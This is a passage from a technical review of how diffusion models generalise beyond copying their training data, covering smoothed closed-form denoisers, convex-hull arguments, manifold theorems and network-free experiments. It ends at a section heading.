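Scarvelis and colleagues smooth the denoiser by evaluating it at M randomly perturbed copies of the noisy point and averaging the results:

$$D_h(x;\sigma)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M D(x+h\,\varepsilon_m;\sigma).$$

The perturbations ε_m are random with mean zero, and h is the smoothing width. Using D_h in an ordinary flow-matching sampler gives a smoothed closed-form diffusion model, which needs the training set and the random perturbations but no neural network.

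At low noise, D returns the training example nearest to its input, so D_h returns the average of the examples nearest to each of the M perturbed copies of x. If x is deep inside one cell, all the copies have the same nearest example, and D_h returns that example. If x is near a boundary, some copies fall on the other side, and D_h returns an average of examples from both sides.

A similar description holds at every noise level. The squared distance from a perturbed copy to example y_i is

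$$\|x+h\varepsilon_m-y_i\|^2=\|x-y_i\|^2+h\,u_{i,m}+\text{(terms without } i),\qquad u_{i,m}=-2\langle\varepsilon_m,y_i\rangle .$$

The terms that don't depend on the example index i cancel in the softmax, so perturbing the point is equivalent to adding a random offset to its squared distance from each example.

By Tweedie's formula, each of the M denoisers equals x plus σ² times the gradient of the logarithm of a sum over training examples. Averaging them gives the gradient of the logarithm of a product of M such sums. Multiplying out the product gives N^M terms, one for every ordered list of M training examples, with repeats allowed. Scarvelis and colleagues call such a list an M-tuple. For tuple k, let c_k be the barycentre and V_k the average squared distance of its members from c_k. A standard identity for squared distances gives

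$$\sum_{m=1}^M\|x-y_{i_m}\|^2=M\left(\|x-c_k\|^2+V_k\right),$$

and the smoothed denoiser becomes

$$D_h(x;\sigma)=\sum_{k}W_k\,c_k,\qquad W_k\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{M}{2\sigma^2}\left(\|x-c_k\|^2+V_k+h\,\bar u_k\right)\right),$$

where ū_k is the average offset of the tuple's members. This has the same form as the exact denoiser, but with the barycentres of all M-tuples in place of the training examples.

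The term V_k gives more weight to tuples whose members are close together. Without the random offsets, this preference would bring back copying of training examples, because ‖x − c_k‖² + V_k is the average squared distance from x to the tuple's members, which is smallest when every member is the training example nearest to x. A tuple of different examples gets the most weight only when the offsets outweigh the difference in this average distance.

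Scarvelis and colleagues then work out where samples end up. The sampler's last step returns the value of D_h at that step. As the number of steps grows, the last step happens at a lower noise level, and the softmax concentrates its weight on one tuple. In the limit, every sample is the barycentre of an M-tuple of training examples. With fewer steps, a sample can be a weighted average of several barycentres, which also lies in the convex hull.

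### Three training points

If three training examples lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, M = 2 gives six possible outputs, the three corners and the midpoints of the three sides. M = 4 gives fifteen, because the sampler can also reach the quarter points of each side and three points in the interior. For N examples and M = 2, there are N(N − 1)/2 midpoints, so 1,000 training images give 499,500 possible new ones.

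Suppose a point is on the side AB, 0.4 from A, just before the last step. The perturbations are standard Gaussian and h = 0.1. Each perturbed copy has about a 16% chance of moving more than 0.1 towards B, which puts it nearer to B than to A. With M = 2, the sampler then has a 71% chance of landing on A, 27% on the midpoint and 2.5% on B.

A theorem about possible end points does not show how often the sampler reaches each one. Scarvelis and colleagues work out the frequencies for a simplified sampler that takes only the last step and draws the offsets from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the mathematics easy. The output is then the average of M independent draws from the training set, with replacement, where example y_i has a probability proportional to exp(−‖x − y_i‖²/h). When h is very small, every draw is the nearest example. When h is very large, all examples are equally likely, which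 gives these figures for the triangle:

| M | Possible outputs | Chance that the output is a training example | Typical (root-mean-square) distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 6 | 33% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.7% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 66 | 0.005% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 5,151 | practically zero | 0.06 |

As M grows, the possible outputs fill the triangle, but with heavy smoothing the actual outputs cluster around its centre. Yao and Paulin (2026), in *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing*, saw both effects with 500 training points drawn from two patterns in the plane, a checkerboard and a pair of spirals. Raising h spread the samples towards the convex hull of the training set, so many fell outside the pattern, while raising M gathered the samples around local centroids.

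Taking many steps at a fixed h makes the crowding worse. For the training points −1 and +1, Gaussian perturbations and a very large M, the smoothed denoiser at low noise is 2Φ(x/h) − 1. The sampler moves each sample towards the denoiser's output at each step, so samples can settle only where x = 2Φ(x/h) − 1. If h is above about 0.80, the only solution is the midpoint, and every sample ends there. At h = 0.5, samples settle at about −0.94 or +0.94, and no fixed h spreads them evenly over the interval.

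In Chen's analysis they do spread out, because his ramp corresponds to a smoothing width that approaches half the gap between the training points as the noise level σ falls. This works neatly when all the gaps are equal, but the gaps in real data vary.

### Curved data and blurred pictures

Averages of nearby training examples are useful only if they resemble the data. If the data manifold is flat, the averages lie on it. On a curve with radius R, the midpoint between two examples a small distance ℓ apart lies about ℓ²/(8R) off the curve. Doubling the number of evenly spaced examples therefore cuts this error to about a quarter. On the unit circle, for example, going from eight to sixteen points reduces it from 0.08 to about 0.02.

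The improvement is much slower when the data vary in many directions. Halving the spacing on a manifold of intrinsic dimension 20 takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many examples. Scarvelis and colleagues expect their sampler to work where the examples are dense and the manifold is nearly flat, but they say its bias alone is unsuitable for sparsely sampled manifolds in high dimensions.

The error also depends on the directions of the smoothing. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that samples lie further from a curved manifold when smoothing is equal in all directions than when it is adapted to the manifold's shape. But Yao and Paulin point out that nobody knows this shape in practice.

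Averaging M independent draws divides their variance by M, which is why the triangle's outputs drift to the centre. Yao and Paulin correct this loss of spread by generating many samples together and, at every step, forcing the mean and covariance of the whole group to match those of the training data, plus a small allowance for noise. On a circle, this restored the shape over a thirteenfold range of smoothing widths. But covariance describes only the overall spread, so matching it doesn't ensure that each sample looks realistic.

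Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives something like a double exposure. If the pixel values of two unrelated images vary independently by the same amount, their average has 29% less contrast. Scarvelis and colleagues report softer details in their sampler's pixel-space images, and they say that averages of natural images typically don't look natural unless the images are well aligned. When they averaged compressed representations of faces instead of pixels, they got plausible and varied images. Trained diffusion models produce sharp pictures, so they can't generalise by averaging whole images pixel by pixel.

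### New data in high dimensions lie outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) raise another objection in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They define interpolation as landing inside the convex hull of the training set, and argue that new data almost never do so in more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost surely lies in the hull of N earlier ones if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside it if N is below. This threshold is about 11 trillion examples for d = 100, and about 10⁴⁵⁹ for CIFAR-10 images, where d = 3,072.

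Photographs do not fill a ball, but even data on a low-dimensional manifold can require exponentially many examples to keep new points in the hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested a one-dimensional path that runs between the corners of a high-dimensional simplex, and the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the space. The number depended on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data. When the data came from a fixed four-dimensional flat subspace, adding dimensions to the surrounding space did not change the number needed.

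They found the same pattern in real images, both in small sets of pixels and in a trained classifier's 512-number representation. With 10 numbers chosen at random from that representation, 92% of CIFAR test images were in the hull of the training set. The share fell to 21% with 20 numbers and to zero with 30. A point inside the hull stays inside when some of its coordinates are dropped, so the share for the full representation cannot be higher than any of these.

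Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be computed in the low-dimensional space underlying a network's activations. He used a second network to compress the 128 activations in the last hidden layer of classifiers trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and most test images lay inside the training set's hull in that compressed space.

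The two results are compatible, because a curve can be straight in one set of coordinates and bent in another. But Balestriero and colleagues warn that compression can make points seem to lie inside a hull when they do not. When they used eight common methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, the drawings no longer showed that every corner lies outside the hull of the others. In addition, Bonnasse-Gahot's classifiers need to retain only what identifies a category, whereas an image generator has to produce every detail.

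Hull membership is a crude test. A new point on a circle is always outside the hull of the training points, however many there are. But with 1,000 evenly spaced training points on a circle of radius 1, it is never more than 0.000005 outside. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training examples predicted a classifier's accuracy better than hull membership did.

The objection does limit what smoothing can achieve. Averaging the denoiser over perturbed copies of its input keeps its output inside the convex hull of the training images. Almost all photographs lie outside that hull, so a sampler that smooths in pixel space can't reproduce their true distribution. It could still come close if the photographs lay near the hull, but the sparse data and blurred averages suggest that they don't.

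### Networks that add training examples together

The outputs of trained networks can lie outside the hull. Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and an unpenalised linear connection, as Chen did. At each noise level, they required the network to return training example x_n exactly for every input within a distance ρ of it, where ρ is small and proportional to σ. Of the networks that met this requirement, they chose the one with the smallest weight penalty.

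The exact solution is available for only a few arrangements of the data. In the main one, an example x₀ is at the origin and the others, x₁ to x_{N−1}, are at right angles to each other. Let L_n be the length of x_n and u_n its direction. The cheapest network is

$$D(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N-1} r_n(u_n\!\cdot x)\,u_n,$$

where r_n is a ramp that stays at 0 up to ρ, rises in a straight line, and stays at L_n from L_n − ρ onwards. Each ramp has the same shape as Chen's, and the network applies them separately and adds the results.

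With training examples at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the convex hull is a triangle. For an input at (1, 1), both ramps are at their maximum, so the network returns (1, 1), the sum of two examples, which lies about 0.71 outside the hull. The exact denoiser would return (0.5, 0.5), because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally near. The training loss at low noise has almost no influence on the network's output at (1, 1), since noisy examples hardly ever land there.

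Pictures on a black background illustrate what such a sum might look like. Black pixels have the value zero, so an all-black image is at the origin. Two pictures whose objects don't overlap are at right angles as vectors, because no pixel is lit in both. Their sum shows both objects at full brightness, while their average shows both at half brightness. Zeno and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion can combine foreground and background objects that it has memorised.

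The possible sums are the 2^(N−1) corners of a box, and only N of these corners are training examples. If the noise level stays fixed and a point keeps moving towards the denoiser's output, it ends at the nearest corner. In an ordinary sampler the noise level falls, and some points stop before they reach a corner, which Zeno and colleagues call "early stopping". On a ramp, the sampler multiplies a point's distance from the middle by about exp(2κσ₀/L), where σ₀ is the starting noise level and κ = ρ/σ. For L = 2, κ = 1 and σ₀ = 0.2 this factor is 1.22, close to the 1.25 from Chen's formula. A point that starts on a ramp ends part of the way along that side of the box, while a point on the flat parts of all the ramps ends at a corner. Starting at a higher noise level widens the flat parts, so more points reach the corners.

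They tested the theory with 31 such examples in 30 dimensions. They trained 150 networks, one per noise level, to fit the noisy examples almost exactly with small weights. At a low noise level, 98.6% of the sums of two examples were stable, meaning that points placed there stayed close by. About 83% of sums of three and 25% of sums of four were stable, because small errors in the trained networks matter more when a sum includes more examples. In full sampling runs, many samples ended near sums, although more ended near training examples. When the team trained with ordinary methods and no weight decay, samples ended only near training examples or elsewhere on the surface of the box. When they added weight decay, some samples ended near sums again.

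Whether samples leave the hull depends strongly on the angles between the examples. Zeno and colleagues also solved the case of an obtuse simplex, where the directions from x₀ to the other examples are all more than 90° apart. In this case, the sum of two examples of length 1 is stable only if the cosine of the angle between them is above −ρ. At 100°, ρ must be above 0.17, so the sum stops being stable as the noise falls. Samples that start near the line from x₀ to another example end on that line, inside the hull.

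Random data points in high dimensions are nearly at right angles when measured from the origin, which Zeno and colleagues give as a reason for studying this case. But the result also needs a training example at the origin. Without one, the angles have to be measured from another training example, and for random points of similar length they are close to 60°, so any three points form a nearly equilateral triangle. For an exactly equilateral triangle and a fixed noise level, Zeno and colleagues show that a point starting near a side moves to that side and then along it to a corner, so it ends on a training example rather than at a sum of training examples. They had no exact solution for larger sets of equally spaced points.

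## Theory: smoothing the score spreads samples along the data manifold

A sample that differs from the training examples can lie off the data manifold, which usually means a blurred or noisy picture, or on the manifold at a place with no training example, which is what people want from a generative model. Several groups have proved theorems that treat the two cases separately, and they agree that errors in the score along the manifold produce the useful new samples. Smoothing the score causes mostly errors of this kind, provided the manifold curves only slightly over the smoothing width.

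### A limited error leaves samples on the data

*Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds* (Pidstrigach, 2022) studies samplers that add fresh random noise at every step. If the error in the score stays below a fixed limit as σ falls to zero, such a sampler has the same support (the set of places where its outputs can land) as it would with the exact score, and only how often outputs land in each place changes.

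In one test, Pidstrigach used data that filled a circle of radius 1, added a constant downward push of length 1 to the exact score, and started the sampler from the wrong distribution. The samples still landed on the circle, though too many were on its lower right. When nine evenly spaced points replaced the circle, the samples landed only on those points. So a model generates points on the manifold if its score stays within a fixed distance of the true score, but copies its training set if its score stays within a fixed distance of the empirical score.

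The score's pull towards the data grows as the noise level σ falls, so it can outweigh a fixed error in the score. For an image with 3,072 values, the exact score at a typical noisy point has a length of about 55/σ, which is roughly 28,000 at σ = 0.002. Pidstrigach added 1 to every component of the empirical score for CIFAR-10, an error of length 55, and the outputs were still near-copies of training images, mostly white ones. Subtracting 1 instead gave mostly black ones.

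The proof uses the sampler's own noise. An unlucky draw of noise could have caused the same push as a small error in the score, so the sampler with the error follows the same paths as the exact one, with different probabilities. The argument works if the squared error, added up over the run, stays finite. For an error of size C/σ^a, the sum is

$$\int C^2\sigma^{-2a}\,d(\sigma^2),$$

which is finite when a is below 1 and infinite when a = 1. To escape copying, then, the error has to grow about as fast as the score itself.

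Chen's ramp is exactly at this threshold. With δ = κσ, his loss approaches a constant as σ shrinks. The loss multiplies the squared score error by σ², so the typical error grows like 1/σ. Pidstrigach found that in a trained CIFAR-10 network, the distance from the empirical score was very small at first and exploded near the end of sampling.

An exploding error is necessary for new samples, but it could just as well produce garbage. What matters is the direction of the error.

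### Averaging the score averages the log-density

*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* starts from a short identity. If the random perturbation ξ has the same distribution at every point x, one can swap the average and the gradient:

$$\mathbb E_\xi\big[\nabla\log p(x+\xi;\sigma)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[\log p(x+\xi;\sigma)\big].$$

The smoothed score is therefore the exact score of a different density,

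$$p_h(x;\sigma)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\mathbb E_\xi[\log p(x+\xi;\sigma)]\big).$$

Smoothing the score takes a geometric average of the original density over nearby points. A kernel density estimate takes the ordinary average, and the two behave very differently near the edge of the data. If the density is 0.5 at one point and 0.0001 at another, the ordinary average is about 0.25 and the geometric average is about 0.007. With the geometric average, a point keeps a high density only if few nearby points have a density near zero.

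A Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 0.1 shows the difference between smoothing a density and smoothing its logarithm. Smoothing the density with width h = 1 gives a Gaussian with standard deviation √(σ² + h²), or about 1.005. The log-density is −x²/2σ² plus a constant, and averaging it over perturbations of width h gives −(x² + h²)/2σ² plus the same constant. The added term, −h²/2σ², doesn't depend on x, so normalisation removes it and the standard deviation stays at 0.1.

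An ordinary sampler that follows the smoothed scores does not produce exactly p_h, because the smoothed densities at different noise levels are not noised versions of one another. Adding enough correction steps makes the sampler produce p_h. These steps are small random moves at a fixed noise level that bring the samples closer to the distribution the score describes. The paper models the sampler's output as p_h at the noise level where sampling stops.

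### The proof for flat data

Suppose all the training examples lie on a flat surface of dimension d* in a space of dimension d. Split each point x into its position u along the surface and its offset v from the surface. Training example i has position u_i and offset zero, so ‖x − y_i‖² = ‖u − u_i‖² + ‖v‖². Up to a constant, the log-density of the noised training set is

$$\log\sum_{i=1}^N\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-u_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

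The logarithm of a sum of exponentials, or LogSumExp, has a convenient property. Adding the same number to every exponent adds that number to the result. The term with ‖v‖² is the same for every training example, so it comes out of the sum:

$$\log p(x;\sigma)=\underbrace{\log\sum_{i=1}^N\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-u_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}_{\text{tangential}}-\underbrace{\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}}_{\text{normal}}+\text{const}.$$

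We now average over mean-zero perturbations, each with a part ξ_u along the surface and a part ξ_v off it. The tangential term involves only ξ_u. The normal term becomes −(‖v‖² + E‖ξ_v‖²)/2σ², and the added constant has no gradient. So averaging in all directions gives exactly the same score as averaging along the surface alone, for any smoothing width and any number of examples, including the special case of Chen's two points on a line.

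The result also applies in part to curved manifolds, because any N examples lie in a flat subspace of at most N − 1 dimensions. With 1,000 training images of 4,096 values each, smoothing has no effect in at least 3,097 directions. The remaining subspace is still much larger than the data manifold, since it contains every blurred average of the training images.

### How wide the smoothing has to be

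The proof shows that smoothing acts along the surface, but not how far it spreads the samples. A long row of evenly spaced training points gives an idea. Let ℓ be the spacing. At low noise the log-density falls with the squared distance to the nearest training point, which makes a ripple with wavelength ℓ. Smoothing a wave of wavelength ℓ with Gaussian perturbations of width h multiplies its height by exp(−2π²h²/ℓ²). The log-density at a midpoint is then lower than at a training point by about

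$$\frac{\ell^2}{\pi^2\sigma^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi^2h^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

once h is at least ℓ/4. The table converts this into densities.

| Smoothing width h | Density at a midpoint relative to a training point, sampler stopped at σ = ℓ/10 | The same, stopped at σ = ℓ/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007% | practically zero |
| ℓ/4 | 5% | practically zero |
| ℓ/2 | 93% | 0.07% |
| ℓ | 100% | 100% |

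As the smoothing width grows from a quarter of the spacing between training points to the full spacing, the samples go from lying on the training points to covering the row evenly. A short row, such as the two training points −1 and +1, behaves differently because smoothing pulls its ends inwards.

The general version in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* is a lower bound on the density at any point of the manifold, relative to the density at the nearest training example. The bound weakens as the distance to that example grows. It also weakens as the stopping noise σ falls, because σ² is in the denominator of its exponent. According to the paper, points everywhere on the manifold get similar density once σ is small compared with h. The last column in the second row of the table is a counterexample, since h is 25 times σ there. For the density to be similar, the width h also has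 to be comparable to the gaps between examples.

### Curved data

When training points densely fill a circle of radius R, the log-density falls with the squared distance from the circle. Perturbing a point on the circle along its tangent, with standard deviation h, moves it outwards by about h²/(2R) on average. The smoothed log-density therefore peaks about h²/(2R) inside the circle, where the perturbed copies of a point lie on the circle on average.

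For R = 1 and h = 0.1 this shift is 0.005, whereas samples from a kernel density estimate of the same width would typically be about 0.1 away from the circle. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the estimate also scatters samples in all the other directions, which raises their typical distance to 6.4. The shift under score smoothing stays at 0.005, because the flat result covers every direction perpendicular to the circle's plane. Both figures leave out the noise that remains when sampling stops. At this width, 32 evenly spaced points are enough to cover the circle almost evenly. But the shift grows with h, and above about h = 0.63R every sample ends at the centre.

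The main theorem in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* extends this to manifolds of any shape. It compares p_h with an ideal density p_h^M, for which the smoothing moves points only along surfaces at a constant distance from the manifold. Nobody could compute this ideal without knowing the manifold, but it describes what one would like smoothing to do. With high probability over the draw of the training set,

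$$D_q\big(p_h^{\mathcal M}\,\big\|\,p_h\big)\;\lesssim\;\frac{K}{\tau}\,\max\left\{d^*+1,\;\frac{(c^2N)^{-1/d^*}}{\sigma^2}\right\}.$$

D_q is the Rényi divergence of order q, which measures how much two distributions differ and equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence at q = 1. The sign ≲ omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Symbol | Meaning | For a circle of radius R in the plane |
|---|---|---|
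| τ | Reach: the distance up to which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold | R |
| K | Typical change in distance to the manifold when smoothing perturbs a point | about h |
| d* | Intrinsic dimension of the manifold | 1 |
| c | Lowest density of the true data anywhere on the manifold | 1/(2πR) for evenly spread data |
| N | Number of training examples | – |
| σ | Noise level at which sampling stops | – |

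With many examples, the first term in the maximum is larger, so the bound is K(d* + 1)/τ. Smoothing then acts almost entirely along the manifold if the perturbations change the distance to it by much less than its reach. A flat surface has infinite reach, which recovers the exact result. With few examples, the second term is larger. It depends on how the gaps between examples compare with the stopping noise, and stopping earlier makes this term smaller.

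### The theorem in numbers

The theorem has three conditions. K_max, the largest change in distance that any perturbation causes, must be below τ/96. N must exceed a minimum, and the stopping noise must be low enough.

Gaussian perturbations can be arbitrarily large, so strictly speaking the first condition excludes them unless their tails are cut off. Even then, h must be very small relative to τ. For Gaussian smoothing, K is about h√(d − d*). An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, so K is about 64h for a one-dimensional manifold. K_max is at least as large as K, so h must be below about τ/6,100.

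The shortest closed curve with reach τ is a circle of length 2πτ. To cover it evenly, h should be at least half the spacing between examples, which takes about 19,000 examples under the theorem's limit on h. Covering a two-dimensional sphere takes over 100 million. If the manifold lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions, one can apply the theorem inside that subspace, where the limit is much looser. For a circle in its own plane, the limit is τ/96 and the count drops to about 300.

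The condition on N is the harder one to satisfy. Its explicit formula requires at least about 11 billion examples for data spread evenly on a circle of radius 1, whereas 32 points were enough in the direct calculation. The constants come from the method of proof and are of little use for predicting when smoothing works.

A corollary bounds how far samples lie from the manifold, but it has a similar weakness. The bound on the typical distance is at least of order K, which is also the typical distance for a kernel density estimate of the same width. So the corollary can't show that score smoothing keeps samples closer to the manifold than the kernel density estimate does, though this is true on the circle.

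### Several manifolds fit the same examples

So far the theorem assumes that there is one true manifold. With a small training set, many curved surfaces pass through or near all the examples, and the choice of smoothing decides which one the samples follow. A second theorem covers any candidate manifold, including those that miss the examples. Let Δ be the largest distance between a training example and the candidate. With τ, K and d* now measured for the candidate, the divergence is at most of order

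$$\frac{K(d^*+1)}{\tau}+\frac{K\Delta}{\sigma^2}+\frac{K^2\Delta^2d^*}{\tau\,\sigma^2}.$$

The samples closely follow a candidate with a small bound. Sharp bends in the candidate increase the first term of the bound, and a poor fit to the examples increases the second. Because σ is small, a poor fit increases the bound a lot.

K depends on the direction of smoothing. If the perturbations run parallel to a candidate, they barely change the distance to it, so K is small and all three terms shrink. In the paper's plots, the training points came from a wavy circle. Smoothing along the waves gave samples on the wavy curve, and smoothing along the plain circle gave samples on the plain circle. For another dataset, different perturbations produced manifolds with different dimensions and numbers of separate pieces.

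The samples also depended on the smoothing width h. With perturbations equal in all directions, they kept the waves at small h, followed the plain circle at larger h, and collapsed to the centre when h was larger still. The wave calculation for the row of points explains this order. If the waves are gentle, smoothing multiplies their height by exp(−2π²h²/λ²), where λ is their wavelength. Twelve waves around a circle of radius 1 have a wavelength of about 0.52. A width of 0.13 reduces them to 29% of their height, and a width of 0.26 reduces them to under 1%, while shrinking the circle's radius by only about 0.03.

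The theorem's condition that K_max + Δ be at most τ/96 explains the switch better than the third term of the bound, to which the paper attributes it. Waves have a small reach, so as h increases, the wavy curve violates the condition long before the plain circle does. The third term grows like K² and contains 1/τ, which the paper takes to mean that wider smoothing should favour gentler curves. But the term also contains Δ², so it is zero for the wavy curve, which passes through every example, and grows for the plain circle.

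### What remains unproved

Both theorems give upper bounds, so a small bound shows that samples follow a manifold, but a large one doesn't show that they avoid it. The bounds therefore cannot strictly predict which of several manifolds the samples will follow. The paper acknowledges that this would require a matching lower bound. It also does not prove a bound on generalisation error, meaning how far the output distribution is from the true one.

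Smoothing the score is equivalent to smoothing the log-density only if the perturbations have the same distribution everywhere. A trained network probably smooths more in some places than in others, and the theory doesn't cover that yet. Real image manifolds are also highly curved, so the condition on K fails for them at any useful width. The paper concludes that any smoothing networks do along the image manifold must come from their own biases, including those of the architecture.

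*Kernel-Smoothed Scores for Denoising Diffusion* (Gabriel, Ged and colleagues, 2025) studied smoothed scores at the same time with different techniques, and framed the problem as a trade-off between bias and variance. Variance is the part of the error that depends on which examples are in the training set. On the circle, this is the ripple between training points, and wider smoothing removes it. Bias is the part that would remain with unlimited data, such as the inward shift of h²/(2R). *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* plots how badly the smoothed density fits 1,000 points on a true circle as the smoothing width changes. The curve is U-shaped, as this trade-off predicts, with the best fit at an intermediate width.

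### A ridge that the training data define

He, Qiu and Tao (2026), in *Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases*, avoid the question of the true manifold by using the log-density ridge of the noised training set, a surface that can be computed. On a mountain ridge, the ground falls steeply to both sides and changes slowly along the crest. Similarly, at each point of the log-density ridge, the log-density is at a maximum in all but d* directions, and it curves downwards in the directions where it is at a maximum at a rate of order 1/σ². For two training points, the one-dimensional ridge is the straight line through both of them. The ridge moves as the noise level σ falls, and its dimension, d*, is a choice.

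He and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a sample first reaches the neighbourhood of the ridge, then aligns with it, and finally slides along it towards a training example. They also bound the final sample's squared distance from the ridge and its squared distance along the ridge to the nearby training example. Each bound has a part that vanishes as the stopping noise goes to zero, and a part that adds up the denoiser's errors in that direction, with the most weight on errors at low noise.

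This gives a more precise condition than Pidstrigach's for a sample close to one training example. If the denoiser's tangential error, measured at the points the sampler visits, goes to zero as σ does, the bound also goes to zero and the sample ends on the training example. Chen's ramp avoids this because its error doesn't shrink as the noise falls.

When the data lie on a flat manifold, smoothing the score causes no error in the normal direction, so smoothing is a special case of this account. The theorem holds for any learned score, whatever causes its errors. To find where the errors come from, He and colleagues analysed a random-feature network, in which training adjusts only the last layer. With two training points, the error due to the network's limited width is entirely tangential, because the denoiser only has to return zero in the normal direction, and the network can represent that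 exactly. As the network gets wider, the tangential error shrinks and the samples move towards the training points.

They also trained such networks on the points (−3, 0) and (3, 0) with three different loss weightings. All the samples stayed very close to the line through the points. They spread out between the points when the loss gave the denoiser's squared error equal weight at every noise level, but gathered near the two points when it multiplied that error by 1/σ⁴, which heavily emphasises low noise. The weighting of noise levels therefore affects copying, even with the same network and data.

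With three training points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), the ridge bends and the samples follow it, so they do not simply lie on straight lines between examples. For images of handwritten fours and eights, each compressed to 32 numbers, the samples' average distance to the ridge fell until about step 900 of sampling and then levelled off at a small value. Movement along the ridge faded only near the end.

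The theory is less informative about the ridge itself, because the sliding bound applies only near one training example and doesn't give the distribution of samples along the ridge. The ridge comes from the training set, so it can cross regions where no real data lie. Samples in those regions can follow the ridge perfectly and still look nothing like new data.

### Learning the manifold before the distribution

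Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, return to the true manifold and ask how many examples a model needs to find it. Their starting point is the form of the true score at low noise:

$$\nabla\log p(x;\sigma)\approx-\frac{x-\mathrm{Proj}(x)}{\sigma^2}+\text{terms that stay bounded},$$

where Proj(x) is the point of the manifold nearest to x. The first term points straight at the manifold and grows without limit as σ falls. The bounded terms contain the information about where on the manifold the data are dense. A coarse score, with an error that also grows as σ falls but more slowly than 1/σ², can therefore get the density badly wrong and still lead samples to the manifold.

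They measure success by coverage. A model covers the manifold at scale r if every patch of radius r receives at least a fixed fraction of its share of the generated samples. A training set of N examples leaves holes of size about N^(−1/d*). Under their assumptions, the learned manifold is within about N^(−β/d*) of the true one, where β is the number of times the manifold can be differentiated. The generated samples cover the manifold at a scale of about N^(−β/(4d*)), which is finer than the training set's scale when β is above 4.

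| Quantity, for N = 1 million and d* = 20 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from learned to true manifold, N^(−β/d*) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Scale at which samples cover the manifold, N^(−β/(4d*)) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Holes in the training set, N^(−1/d*) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only the trend across a row is informative. For smooth manifolds, the model locates the manifold very precisely, but coverage improves only modestly. Shen and colleagues suspect that the factor of 4 in the coverage rate can be improved.

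In their own training runs, the learned score's alignment with the direction to the manifold rose early and then levelled off. The error in the manifold fell quickly, while copying stayed rare until the network had fitted the score more closely. These results fit the two training times that Urfin and colleagues derived for very wide networks.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. At high noise, the score has to be accurate. At low noise, the loss may exceed its minimum by an amount that grows like 1/σ², but the learned score has to belong to a class in which every score points at the nearest point of some smooth d*-dimensional surface through the training examples. The intrinsic dimension d* has to be known in advance. The empirical score is not in this class, because close to a training example it pulls samples toward that example from all directions, including along the manifold. A model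 restricted to the class therefore cannot copy its training set at low noise, however well it minimises the loss. The rates describe how well such a model would generalise, but the proof does not show why an ordinary network would learn a score of this form.

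## Experiments that smooth the score without a neural network

A trained network departs from the exact denoiser for many reasons, including its architecture, its optimiser, the length of training and the weight that the loss gives to each noise level. When it generates a new image, it is hard to tell which of these was responsible. Several groups have therefore smoothed the exact score directly, without a network. When the smoothing width h is 0, the sampler copies its training set, so anything new at a larger h comes from the smoothing.

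These experiments can show that smoothing is enough to produce novel samples, but not that trained networks produce them the same way. Adibi, Jafari and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* that a transformer can run the smoothed sampler exactly if it receives the training examples as input. But an ordinary image generator has no access to its training examples when it samples.

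### Sampler noise and coarse steps still give copies

Scarvelis and colleagues checked two other possible sources of novelty, one of which was random noise during sampling. They ran the exact, unsmoothed score on 500 points from a checkerboard pattern in the plane, with and without extra noise that faded out by the last step. The average gap between outputs and training points was about 0.0006 in both cases, so the noise did not make the outputs more novel.

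The other is the size of the steps. With fewer steps, the last one happens at a higher noise level, where the denoiser could in principle mix several training examples. The team drew 500 training points from a Gaussian in 100 dimensions and varied the number of steps from 1 to 100. The sampler returned copies of training points with as few as five steps. At the last of five steps, σ is 0.25, and two training points are typically about 14 apart, so the nearest example outweighs any other by a factor of around e¹⁶⁰⁰.

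### Error falls and then rises with the smoothing width

On the same checkerboard, Scarvelis and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the smoothed sampler's output and 5,000 fresh points from the pattern. This distance measures how far the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. As h increased from zero, the distance first fell, because samples began to land between neighbouring training points. At h = 0.26 the samples still followed the pattern. At larger widths the distance rose quickly, and at h = 1 the samples filled the convex hull of the training set, including the empty squares.

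The U-shaped curve for the circle in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* comes from 12 evenly spaced training points at a radius of 1. The earlier calculations for a circle indicate that the useful widths lie within a factor of two or three of each other. Neighbouring training points are 0.52 apart, so filling the gaps takes a width of about 0.26, which moves the samples inwards by only 0.03. Above a width of about 0.63, every sample ends at the centre. Finding a useful width requires held-out data.

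### Butterflies and faces

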